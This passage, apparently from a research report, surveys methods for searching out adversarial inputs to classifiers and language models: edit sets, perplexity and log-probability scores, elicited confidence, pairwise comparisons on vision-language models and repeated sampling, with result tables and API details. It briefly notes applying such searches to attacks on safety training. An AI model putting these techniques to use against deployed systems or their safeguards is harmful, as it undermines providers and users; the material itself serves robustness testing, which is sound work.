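Particle-swarm search also uses a population, but it records the best earlier version of each text. It makes a new substitution in each text, then mixes in words from that earlier version and from the best text in the population. Both methods can get past an edit that looks poor by itself, but they need many queries. *Searching for a Search Method*, a 2020 benchmark of text searches, reports that the number of queries for the genetic search grows with generations × population × substitutes per word. With 20 generations, 60 texts and ten substitutes, that product is 12,000. For particle swarm, the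 product also includes the number of words, so for a 20-word text it is 240,000, although a search that finds a failure stops much earlier.

### The same edit set for every search

New search methods often come with their own rules about which edits are allowed, so a higher success rate may simply reflect looser rules. *BERT is Robust!* is one of several papers that list these differences:

- TextFooler requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.878.
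- BERT-Attack, which asks BERT itself for 48 possible replacements per word, requires only 0.2.
- PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and has no further constraints.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) lists a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for TextFooler, whereas Jin and colleagues report using 0.7. Two tests of the same named method may therefore search different sets of edits.

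When Jin and colleagues removed their sentence-similarity rule, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the average search took 131 queries instead of 166. The search procedure was the same, but without the rule it could make substitutions such as replacing "expressive" with "diction".

*Searching for a Search Method* avoids this problem by running every search on the same three edit sets. One takes substitute words from neighbouring word vectors, one from WordNet and one from HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks words into basic units of meaning. All three require substitutes to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similarity of at least 0.9 on one or more automatic measures. The paper tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on short film reviews, longer Yelp reviews and sentence pairs that the model classifies by whether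 one sentence follows from the other.

These are the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries in successful searches:

| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Ranking by PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 58.2%, 395 | 95.1%, 1,300 |
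| Greedy, no ranking | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

The edit set affects the success rate more than the search does here. Moving from word vectors to HowNet raises deletion ranking's success rate by 58 points, while the best and worst searches on any one edit set differ by at most 24 points. Particle swarm finds more failures than deletion ranking when both use the same edit set, but a tester who compared particle swarm on word vectors with deletion ranking on HowNet would conclude that deletion ranking, the simpler search, finds twice as many with a fraction of the queries.

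Finding those extra failures takes many more queries. Across the whole benchmark, excluding one outlier, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as the wide beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher on average. The genetic search did worse. It used more queries than the wide beam search in 11 of 15 tests and had a higher success rate in one.

The random-order search still uses confidence to choose among the synonyms for each word, so it is not random perturbation. On two of the edit sets, it comes much closer to deletion ranking than the earlier test with TextFooler would suggest. This is probably because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, while the benchmark let the search work through the whole text. With that freedom, a poor order leads to extra edits but doesn't necessarily stop the search from finding a failure.

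The best search method also depends on the query budget. *Searching for a Search Method* varied the budget from 0 to 20,000 queries on Yelp and from 0 to 3,000 on the shorter texts. Random order did well at the smallest budgets because it uses no queries on deletions. On both sets of reviews, the ranked searches did best as the budget increased, until greedy and beam search overtook them at larger budgets.

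On the sentence pairs, ranking used more queries than it saved. With word vectors, the greedy search needed an average of 7 queries per success and deletion ranking needed 22. This can happen when few words have an acceptable substitute. If only five of 20 words have a substitute, and each has just one, trying them all takes six queries, including one for the original text. Ranking takes 21 queries before it tries any substitute.

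### Later tests on language models

The 2020 benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because it tested small classifiers, each trained for one task. Its point about fixed edit sets still holds, and later work has applied it to whole sentences. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) reports that, on a fixed set of candidate sentences, searches that use class probabilities succeed more often than label-only or blind searches.

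*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers language models that return a decision with probabilities instead of text. It tests one such model, Jev, on 862 questions about content such as support tickets and moderated posts. For multiple-choice questions, the search minimises the margin. It uses up to 1,024 queries to edit characters greedily, up to 256 to replace the most important words, and up to 64 for a beam search over paraphrases. Other language models then review the edits and remove those that changed which answer is right.

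Synonym swaps and paraphrases each changed at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. Resending the same question unedited changed 0.17%, so the edits had a real effect. That effect is far smaller than the success rates in the 2020 table, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the models, questions and edit sets all differ.

Hu and colleagues also compared the full search with its first proposed edit. On a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, the first edit changed 13.1% of decisions and the full search changed 43.2%. The sample pools twelve methods, some of which add new text instead of rewording the existing text. The full search also makes many attempts instead of one, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of following the score from the benefit of trying more often.

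### Perplexity as a filter for fluency

Perplexity can score the model's answer and filter out clumsy edits, and it may help predict which phrasings a model handles badly. To filter edits, a separate language model scores the edited text, and the search rejects edits that make the text too improbable. This filtering requires no queries to the model under test.

Researchers can also use perplexity to compare the quality of finished edits. *Searching for a Search Method* used GPT-2 to score the Yelp reviews on which every search had succeeded. When replacement words came from word vectors, perplexity rose by 20% after the wide beam search, 47% after deletion ranking and 59% after random order. The beam search also changed the fewest words, 3.2% compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking and 8.2% for random order.

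Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, though. In a small set of examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest scores, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. A strict filter would keep the repetitive text and reject the well-formed sentence. The filter also doesn't check meaning, so it could accept a review in which "good" has been changed to "bad", because the text is just as fluent.

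### Perplexity as a predictor of failure

A tester might also find weak spots by trying phrasings to which the model assigns low probability. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that models perform better on prompts with lower perplexity, because such wording probably resembles their training data more closely.

They wrote a few prompts for each task, expanded them to around 100 or more by automatic paraphrasing and translation, and combined each prompt with 1,000 inputs. They then compared the average perplexity of each prompt with its accuracy. A negative correlation means that prompts with lower perplexity did better:

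| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Most correlations are negative, as predicted, but their strength varies widely, and two are positive for OPT. Compared with the handwritten prompts, choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, but it lowered Bloom's accuracy on AG News by 12.5 points.

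Perplexity also misses much of what is specific to each model. On the classification tasks, OPT and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. A tester could therefore use a second model to estimate the target model's perplexity fairly well, but would learn less about where the target model fails.

These results concern a prompt's average performance over many inputs. Searching for failures requires predicting which phrasing of a single question will go wrong, and here the evidence is much weaker. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each user request and checked them by hand. For each request, they calculated the correlation between perplexity and answer quality across the 11 versions, including the original.

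For the Llama models, about 45% of requests showed a weak correlation or none (an absolute value of at most 0.3). Positive and negative correlations were almost equally common, so a tester wouldn't know whether to look for high or low perplexity. The stronger correlations mean little individually, because with only 11 versions per request, more than a third of unrelated pairs of measures would exceed 0.3 in absolute value by chance.

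Phrasing still mattered a great deal. Llama-2-70B-chat's average win rate against GPT-4 was 9.4% with the worst version of each request and 54.9% with the best. Cao and colleagues tried to identify the worst version from the model's internal states, but their accuracy was close to chance. The models did little better than guessing when asked which of two versions would produce a better answer. To find the worst version, the tester therefore has to query the model and check the answers.

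Other studies give mixed results, partly because they compare different things. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) found that rewriting prompts to lower their perplexity improved performance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama models were less likely to solve mathematics problems that had higher perplexity. But it compared different problems, and harder problems may use less common language.

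*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) filled logic problems with nonsense words, which raised their perplexity from about 10 to about 30. Perplexity did not reliably predict performance on these problems. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) set up the broader task of predicting which variations of a prompt will work, and existing text-classification methods did poorly at it. Perplexity may help a tester decide which phrasings to try first, but it is a poor substitute for a score computed on the answer.

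### The probability of the correct answer

For generated text, the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence is the log-probability of the correct answer given the question. If the answer has tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The search edits the question x and keeps changes that lower this sum. It needs a model that returns the probability of an answer the tester chooses, not just of the answer the model generates.

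The tester can also choose a wrong answer and try to make it more likely. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, did this with 347 multiple-choice questions that all the models under test had initially answered correctly. They targeted the most likely wrong option, so they only had to measure the log-probability of a single letter. In each round, one language model proposes rewordings, and the search keeps those that make the wrong letter more likely than the best version so far does. A stronger, more expensive model then checks only these rewordings, to confirm that the meaning and the right answer are unchanged. The best remaining versions go into the next round, which makes this a beam search over whole questions.

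Liang and colleagues, for example, change "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" to "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Their edit set includes changes that substituting synonyms could not produce. They report higher success rates than an existing gradient-based method, with almost no changes of meaning. Like perplexity, their objective has no fixed threshold for failure, because with four options a wrong letter can be the most likely at a probability of 0.26 or still come second at 0.49.

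Each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a sum favours short answers. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 scores higher than a four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7, since the product of the four is only 0.24. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it ranks the four-token answer higher. This difference matters when the search compares answers of different lengths. When the search keeps the answer fixed and edits only the question, the number of tokens stays the same, so the sum and the perplexity rank the edits identically.

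Most tokens in a long answer may have nothing to do with whether it is right. Suppose the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One edit to the question cuts the probability of the opening "The" from 0.9 to 0.3, because the model now tends to reply with just the name of the city. Another cuts the probability of "Canberra" from 0.9 to 0.45. The first edit lowers the log-probability by 1.10 and the second by 0.69, so the search picks the first, even though it changed only the format of the reply. Asking for a one-word answer or a multiple-choice letter avoids this, as does scoring only the tokens that carry the answer.

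*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 on HellaSwag, which scores whole answer strings, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, which scores a single token. The agreement on long answers may therefore come partly from the scoring method, and it may not carry over to one-word answers.

A correct answer can also have several wordings, which split the probability between them. Suppose a model answers "car" with probability 0.60, "automobile" with 0.10 and "truck", which is wrong, with 0.30. After an edit, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. In a search that tracks only "car", the score halves and falls below that of the wrong answer. But the combined probability of the two correct wordings has fallen only from 0.70 to 0.68, and the most likely answer is now "automobile", which is correct.

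Acceptable wordings of an answer compete for probability, and adding up their probabilities fixes this when the tester can list them all. Gonen and colleagues instead put the possible labels in the prompt, partly to reduce this competition. Neither method may be practical for open-ended answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording to log-likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. When a language model judged the answers instead, performance varied much less between prompts. A tester can still use log-probability to choose the next edit, but should count a failure only after reading the answer the model generates.

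## What can a tester do when the model returns only text?

Several leading commercial models return no token log-probabilities, so searches such as TextFooler won't work on them without changes. A tester can still get a score from the text alone by asking the model how confident it is, asking it to compare two versions of an input, or asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

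### Which models return log-probabilities in 2026

OpenAI lets developers set reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out any request for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it.

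Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language page on running Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability field in Claude's responses as always empty.

Google's position is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers later complained on Google's forum that the feature had stopped working. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer got an error message that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support it, although the same request had worked until that day. Another user said it had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from the two newer models. These reports don't settle whether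 Google withdrew the feature on purpose.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's documentation |
| Claude | No, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Anthropic's documentation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Users' reports |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, though reports conflict | Users' reports |

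Models with published weights are a separate case, because anyone who runs one can read all of its logits.

A model that returns log-probabilities may return only a few. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but often failed with a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. The chosen token's log-probability is enough to guide a search on multiple-choice questions, because that token is the correct letter until the model fails.

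A tester who turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities is testing a different configuration of the model. An edit that makes GPT-6.1 Terra fail with reasoning off may not make it fail with reasoning on, so the tester has to retest each failing input at the setting that users will have.

With reasoning on, OpenAI's models don't accept a temperature setting either. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so the same query nearly always gets the same answer. Most published searches on text-only models used a temperature near zero. A tester can't do the same on GPT-6 Astra, and has to expect some variation in the answers to identical queries.

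### Asking the model how confident it is

The search by Formento and colleagues prompts the model twice for every version of a text. In response to the first prompt, the model gives 20 guesses at the label for sentiment and news topics, or 6 for yes/no questions. The second prompt includes those guesses, and the model gives a confidence level for each, from "Highest" to "Lowest".

The levels count as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The method adds up the points for each class, includes a small starting value, and divides by the total over all classes. This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of proportions. If α_c is the total for class c, its score is

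μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ.

In a simplified version with six guesses, each class starts with 1 point. Suppose the model guesses "positive" four times, with levels Highest, High, High and Medium, and "negative" twice, with Low and Lowest. Positive has 1 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 17 points and negative has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the score for positive is 17/21, or 0.81. After an edit, the model guesses "positive" three times (High, Medium, Medium) and "negative" three times (Medium, Medium, Low). The totals are now 11 and 9, so the score falls to 0.55. The label is still positive, but the lower score shows that the edit helped.

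The greedy search picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and keeps a synonym only if it lowers the score of the current class. A second model measures each edited text's similarity to the original, which must be at least 0.84.

Combining many guesses gives the search a finer scale than a single stated confidence would. When Formento and colleagues instead asked Llama-3-8B for one guess and a number between 0 and 1, the success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on film reviews and from 45.7% to 25.9% on yes/no questions, probably because the numbers were too coarse to register small changes. But the simpler method took only 5 hours on the reviews instead of 17.5, presumably because the model had much less text to write.

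#### How well it works

The main experiment tested two language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on film review sentiment (SST2), news article topics (AG-News) and yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). The elicited scores had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.15. Their AUROC was at least 0.88 on the reviews and news articles, but on the yes/no questions it was only 0.66 for Llama and 0.64 for Mistral.

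Formento and colleagues compared their method with two label-only searches, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer. Both begin by replacing many words at once until the answer is wrong. They then improve the text, for instance by restoring original words, and check after each change that the answer is still wrong. A label is enough because the search doesn't have to measure how close a correct answer is to failing.

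Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by the number of queries per failure found. The second number is the average number of queries per attempt, including unsuccessful attempts, divided by the success rate.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Elicited confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews | 90.6% | 8.4%, 296 | 9.7%, 114 | 19.7%, 111 |
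| | News topics | 61.6% | 19.4%, 125 | 26.7%, 163 | 30.7%, 139 |
| | Yes/no questions | 60.2% | 24.7%, 78 | 29.7%, 27 | 45.7%, 19 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 87.9% | 16.1%, 242 | 14.1%, 94 | 17.9%, 130 |
| | News topics | 66.0% | 26.4%, 91 | 20.0%, 174 | 38.3%, 112 |
| | Yes/no questions | 59.9% | 26.2%, 64 | 31.0%, 28 | 39.3%, 22 |

The search guided by elicited confidence has the highest success rate in all six tests, but it is less certain that it needs fewer queries. The paper emphasises the queries used in successful searches, which on film reviews with Llama average 25.6 for elicited confidence and 82.95 for SSPAttack. Over all attempts, elicited confidence averages more queries than SSPAttack, 21.81 against 11.11. SSPAttack used only three or four queries on the reviews where it failed, probably because it stops when its first round of replacements doesn't produce a wrong answer.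 When failed attempts are included, the two methods use almost the same number of queries per wrong answer found on these reviews, and TextHoaxer uses the fewest on news topics for both models.

Even these figures may understate how many calls elicited confidence needs. Each version of a text takes two calls to the model, one for the guesses and one for the confidence levels, and the paper doesn't state whether both count as queries. Indirect evidence suggests that it counts versions of the text rather than calls. Self-Fool, another method in the comparison, calls the model twice in each of up to 20 rounds, yet its reported average is about 21 queries. If the figures for elicited confidence were doubled, SSPAttack would need fewer calls per failure in all six tests, provided that it needs only one call to read a label.

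Running time gives a different ranking again. For the film reviews with Llama, TextHoaxer took 6.5 hours, elicited confidence 17.5 and SSPAttack 23.

High success on the yes/no questions also needs careful interpretation. Llama answered 60% of them correctly, and random guessing on balanced questions would give 50%. A model that knew the answers to a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 60%, and two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Such answers are easy to overturn, so changing them reveals little about robustness.

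In these tests, the search didn't find more failures where calibration was better. For both models, success was lowest on film reviews, where AUROC was highest, and highest on the yes/no questions, where AUROC was lowest. Differences between the tasks probably explain this, but a tester still can't use these measures to predict where the search will do well.

#### Does the elicited score do the work?

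None of the comparisons includes random perturbation. The closest is Self-Fool, which ignores confidence and succeeded on at most 3.6% of inputs. But Self-Fool has the model under test write the synonym swaps, so its edits are not random draws from the same synonym lists. At a temperature near zero, the model may also propose much the same edit every time. Formento and colleagues' "random ranking" comparison isn't a random control either, because it randomizes only the order in which words are tried.

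Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the success comes from trying many synonyms. In a smaller test with Llama, raising the limit from 1 to 50 synonyms per word increased success from 8.2% to 32.6% on film reviews and from 12.7% to 61.9% on yes/no questions. The average search on a review grew from about 5 queries to 62.

One experiment suggests that the score contains useful information. Formento and colleagues used it to rank words by deletion, as TextFooler does with class probabilities, and edited the top words instead of random ones. Success rose in five of six tests, for example from 19.7% to 28.3% on film reviews with Llama and from 38.3% to 49.6% on news topics with Mistral. The synonym lists and the acceptance rule stayed the same, so most of the gain must come from knowing which words to edit. Successful searches needed 35% to 62% more queries, because testing each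 deletion takes a query. The exception was Llama on the yes/no questions, which are so short that a limit of five words already covers most of what the search could edit, and ranking can't help much.

The method also works on GPT-4o, a commercial model, using only the text of its replies. With up to 20 synonyms per word, it succeeded on 14.6% of reviews, 9.2% of news articles and 29.7% of yes/no questions, compared with 5.3%, 1.1% and 20.0% for SSPAttack. With the same number of synonyms, its success rates against Llama were about twice as high, at 25.9%, 24.6% and 60.0%. Success against GPT-4o rose to 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8% when the search used up to 50 synonyms per word, ranked the words and could edit more of them. With these changes, successful searches on news articles took an average of 412 queries.

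At a temperature of 0.7, the success rate was much higher, at 35.8% on reviews with Llama and 78.4% on news with Mistral. Some of these failures may be accidents, since a model that picks tokens at random sometimes gives a wrong answer even to an unedited text. If the answer to a borderline text is wrong 3% of the time whatever the edit, a search that tries 25 versions has a 53% chance of finding at least one error. Resending each failing text a few times would separate these accidents from edits with a repeatable effect.

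#### How the wording of the question matters

The prompt that asks for confidence affects the score, even when the answer stays the same. Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, placed one of three sentences before the prompts that Formento and colleagues used and measured calibration on the same models and tasks. One sentence asked for a comprehensive analysis, one recommended several perspectives, and one told the model to verify the relevant information carefully before responding. These are the results for the request to verify:

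| Model | Task | ECE without | ECE with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| | News topics | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.929 | 0.883 |
| | Yes/no questions | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.661 | 0.691 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.154 | 0.167 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| | News topics | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.883 | 0.890 |
| | Yes/no questions | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.636 | 0.536 |

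Llama's ECE fell with every sentence on every task, but the other results don't support the paper's description of the improvement as consistent. For Mistral, ECE rose in five of nine cases and AUROC fell in eight. With the request to verify, Mistral's confidence on the yes/no questions separated the two groups of cases barely better than chance. A wording that helps on one model may therefore hurt on another, so a tester has to check it on the model being tested.

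Chen and colleagues then built a search that combines the three sentences, and it found many more failures than the original. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 19.7% to 33.9% with Llama and from 17.9% to 30.2% with Mistral. On the yes/no questions, it rose from 45.7% to 77.0% with Llama and from 39.3% to 75.7% with Mistral.

But the new search also masks part of the text and has a language model fill the gap, in addition to swapping synonyms. Mistral's results on the yes/no questions suggest that these new edits account for a good part of the gain, because success nearly doubled there even though all three sentences lowered AUROC. A fair test of the wording would keep the edits fixed and change only the prompt.

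The same search succeeded on only 12.4% of the yes/no questions with Gemma2-9B and 23.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. So results from Llama and Mistral are a poor guide to other models, even those of similar size.

Since wording shifts the score, a tester should also use the same prompt throughout a search. Otherwise a fall in confidence may come from a change in the prompt rather than from the edit to the input.

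### Asking the model to compare two inputs

A model that can't give a useful numerical confidence score may still be able to compare two inputs and pick the less convincing one. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images.

To see what goes wrong with ratings, the researchers first ran Square Attack on an image of a dog, using the logits of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model with published weights, to decide which changes to keep. At each step they also asked the model to rate its confidence, from 1 to 100, that the image contained a dog. Nearly all of its answers were 0, 5 or 95. The logits showed steady progress that the ratings missed, so a search using only the ratings would have gone long stretches with no indication of which changes helped.

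The researchers then showed the model two images at a time, the current one and a proposed change, and asked whether the second was less likely to contain the object. On average, the answers matched the difference in logits well. When the model wrongly preferred the new image, the two images had nearly equal logits, so accepting it did little harm. More often, the model failed to recognise a real improvement. This error slows the search by discarding a useful change, but doesn't push it in the wrong direction.

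To turn this into a search, Zhang and colleagues kept Square Attack's way of proposing changes but replaced its acceptance rule. The search keeps a new square if the model judges the changed image less likely to show the object. These comparisons don't show how large the difference is or how close the model is to an error, so the tester also has to ask the model from time to time whether the image contains the object, and count a "no" as a failure.

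#### Results on ten models

The test used 57 ImageNet photos that every model initially recognised. It allowed up to 1,000 queries and a change of up to 32/255 to each pixel value. That pixel limit is about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.5 times the limit in the earlier ImageNet tests of Square Attack.

One baseline ran the search with log-probabilities on the models that return them. The other used transfer. The researchers altered images to mislead three versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model with published weights, and then showed those images to the target model. They also tried starting a search by comparison from the transferred images.

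| Model | Comparisons | Log-probabilities | Transfer | Transfer, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
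| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Comparisons alone found failures in every model, but they are a weak substitute for log-probabilities, which did better on five of the six models where both were available. The exception was Llama-3.2-90B, with 10.5% for log-probabilities and 28.1% for comparisons.

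Transfer also beat comparisons on nine of the ten models, and it needs no queries to the target model before the final check. It is therefore a good first choice for a tester who has a suitable second model. Transfer did especially well on the GPT models, which Zhang and colleagues suspect use an image encoder similar to CLIP.

Comparisons were most useful after transfer. For Claude Opus 4, transfer alone succeeded on 18 images and comparisons alone on 15, but together they succeeded on 37, more than the sum of the two. Comparisons added only one image each for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where transfer had already found most of the failures.

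Like the experiment with elicited confidence, this one has no random control. Square Attack's starting stripes can cause an error before the model has given any feedback, and the large pixel limit makes this more likely. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B roughly indicate how often this happens. The model picked the first image in every comparison, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers couldn't have guided the search. The search still succeeded on 3 of the 57 images. The same stripes might cause more or fewer errors on other models.

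Before starting a search, a tester can quickly check whether the model is comparing the images by swapping their order. If the model picks the same position both times, it isn't comparing them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest asking several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, three votes raise this to 78%. The benefit disappears if the model repeats the same mistake, as it often will at a temperature near zero.

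#### Are more capable models easier to search?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and better models are easier to search because they make better comparisons. The results clearly support this only for Qwen, where the number of successes out of 57 rises from 3 to 12 to 27 as the model grows. The larger Llama model has 16 successes and the smaller one has 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini has 20, fewer than GPT-4o mini's 29. Among the Claude models, Haiku 3.5 has 26, Sonnet 3.7 has 8 and Opus 4 has 15, so the smallest is the easiest to search.

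For Qwen, the rise comes from better answers to the comparison question, not from greater fragility. When the search could read log-probabilities, it succeeded on 93.0% of images with the 3B model and 82.5% with the 72B model. The largest model was the hardest to mislead in that setting, but it was the easiest when the tester had to rely on the model's reports about itself.

The evidence is somewhat better on the targeted task, where the model must report a particular object that isn't there and not report the one that is. Comparisons never succeeded with Qwen and Llama, which couldn't tell which image was closer to this more complicated goal, although the task was possible on both models with log-probabilities. Comparisons did help with stronger models, most of all with GPT-5 mini, where success rose from 70.1% to 79.0%. A model needs a certain level of ability before comparisons can steer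 a search, but above that level the tests show no steady relation between ability and success.

Zhang and colleagues also applied comparisons to attacks on the safety training and instruction-following of language models.

### Asking the same question many times

If a model's answers vary, the tester can estimate its confidence in the right answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often that answer comes back. Researchers often measure agreement between the answers instead, called self-consistency. In a search for failures, the tester knows the right answer, so counting it avoids mistaking a model that is consistently wrong for one that is confident and right.

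This estimate doesn't depend on how well the model describes its own uncertainty. For a one-word answer without reasoning, at temperature 1, the share of right answers approaches the model's probability of giving the right answer, which the provider doesn't disclose. For a longer answer, the tester can count "car" and "automobile" as the same so that different wordings don't split the probability. With reasoning on, the share also reflects errors made during the reasoning, which the log-probability of the final answer wouldn't reflect.

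The disadvantage is the number of queries. If the true share of right answers is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.9, an estimate from 100 queries has a standard error of 0.03, and one from 20 queries has a standard error of 0.067. The search compares two such estimates, one for the current text and one for the edited text, so the error in the difference combines both. At a threshold of two standard errors of that difference, detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 350 queries for each version, and detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 takes about 15 for each.

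Repeated sampling works worst when the model is very confident. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.0001 to 0.001. A tester with log-probabilities would see this tenfold increase, but 100 queries would probably return 100 right answers both before and after the edit. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading because even a model that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering all 100 queries correctly.

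At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always repeats the same answer. The share of samples giving any particular answer is then 0 or 1, so the tester learns no more than the label. The tester could vary the input instead, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they added random noise to an image and counted the labels.

Formento and colleagues measured the calibration of repeated sampling, using 20 samples at temperature 1. On film reviews and news topics, it had a lower ECE than elicited confidence for both models (for example, 0.052 versus 0.126 for Llama on reviews). On the yes/no questions its ECE was much higher, at 0.211 versus 0.049 for Llama and 0.367 versus 0.130 for Mistral. The AUROC of the two methods never differed by more than about 0.04. They didn't run a search with repeated sampling because every edited text would need 20 calls. The average search against Llama on film reviews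 tried about 22 versions of the text, which would have taken about 436 calls with repeated sampling.

The tester can save some queries by sampling in stages. Suppose the model answers the original correctly 95% of the time and the tester is looking for edits that reduce this to 50%. If the tester queries the model five times on each edited text and keeps only the texts with at most three correct answers, this finds 81% of such edits and keeps 2% of those that have no effect. The tester then spends further queries on the remaining texts. This filter discards most edits with smaller effects, so it is better suited to finding single edits that do a lot of damage than to building up a failure from many small steps.

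## How many queries should guidance save over random perturbation?

The number of queries guidance saves depends on how rare failures are and on whether the score reflects partial progress towards them. We can use elementary probability to work out how large the saving can be and when there is none.

### The cost of drawing at random

Let p be the chance that one random draw from the edit set makes the model wrong. The draws are independent, so random perturbation takes 1/p queries on average, and the chance of finding at least one failure within N queries is

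1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 0.01, random perturbation needs 100 queries on average to find a failure. The chance of finding one within 100 queries is only 63%, and a tester who wants a 95% chance needs 299. When p is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/p queries. So if 3,000 random queries produce no failure, p is probably below 0.001, but rarer failures may still exist.

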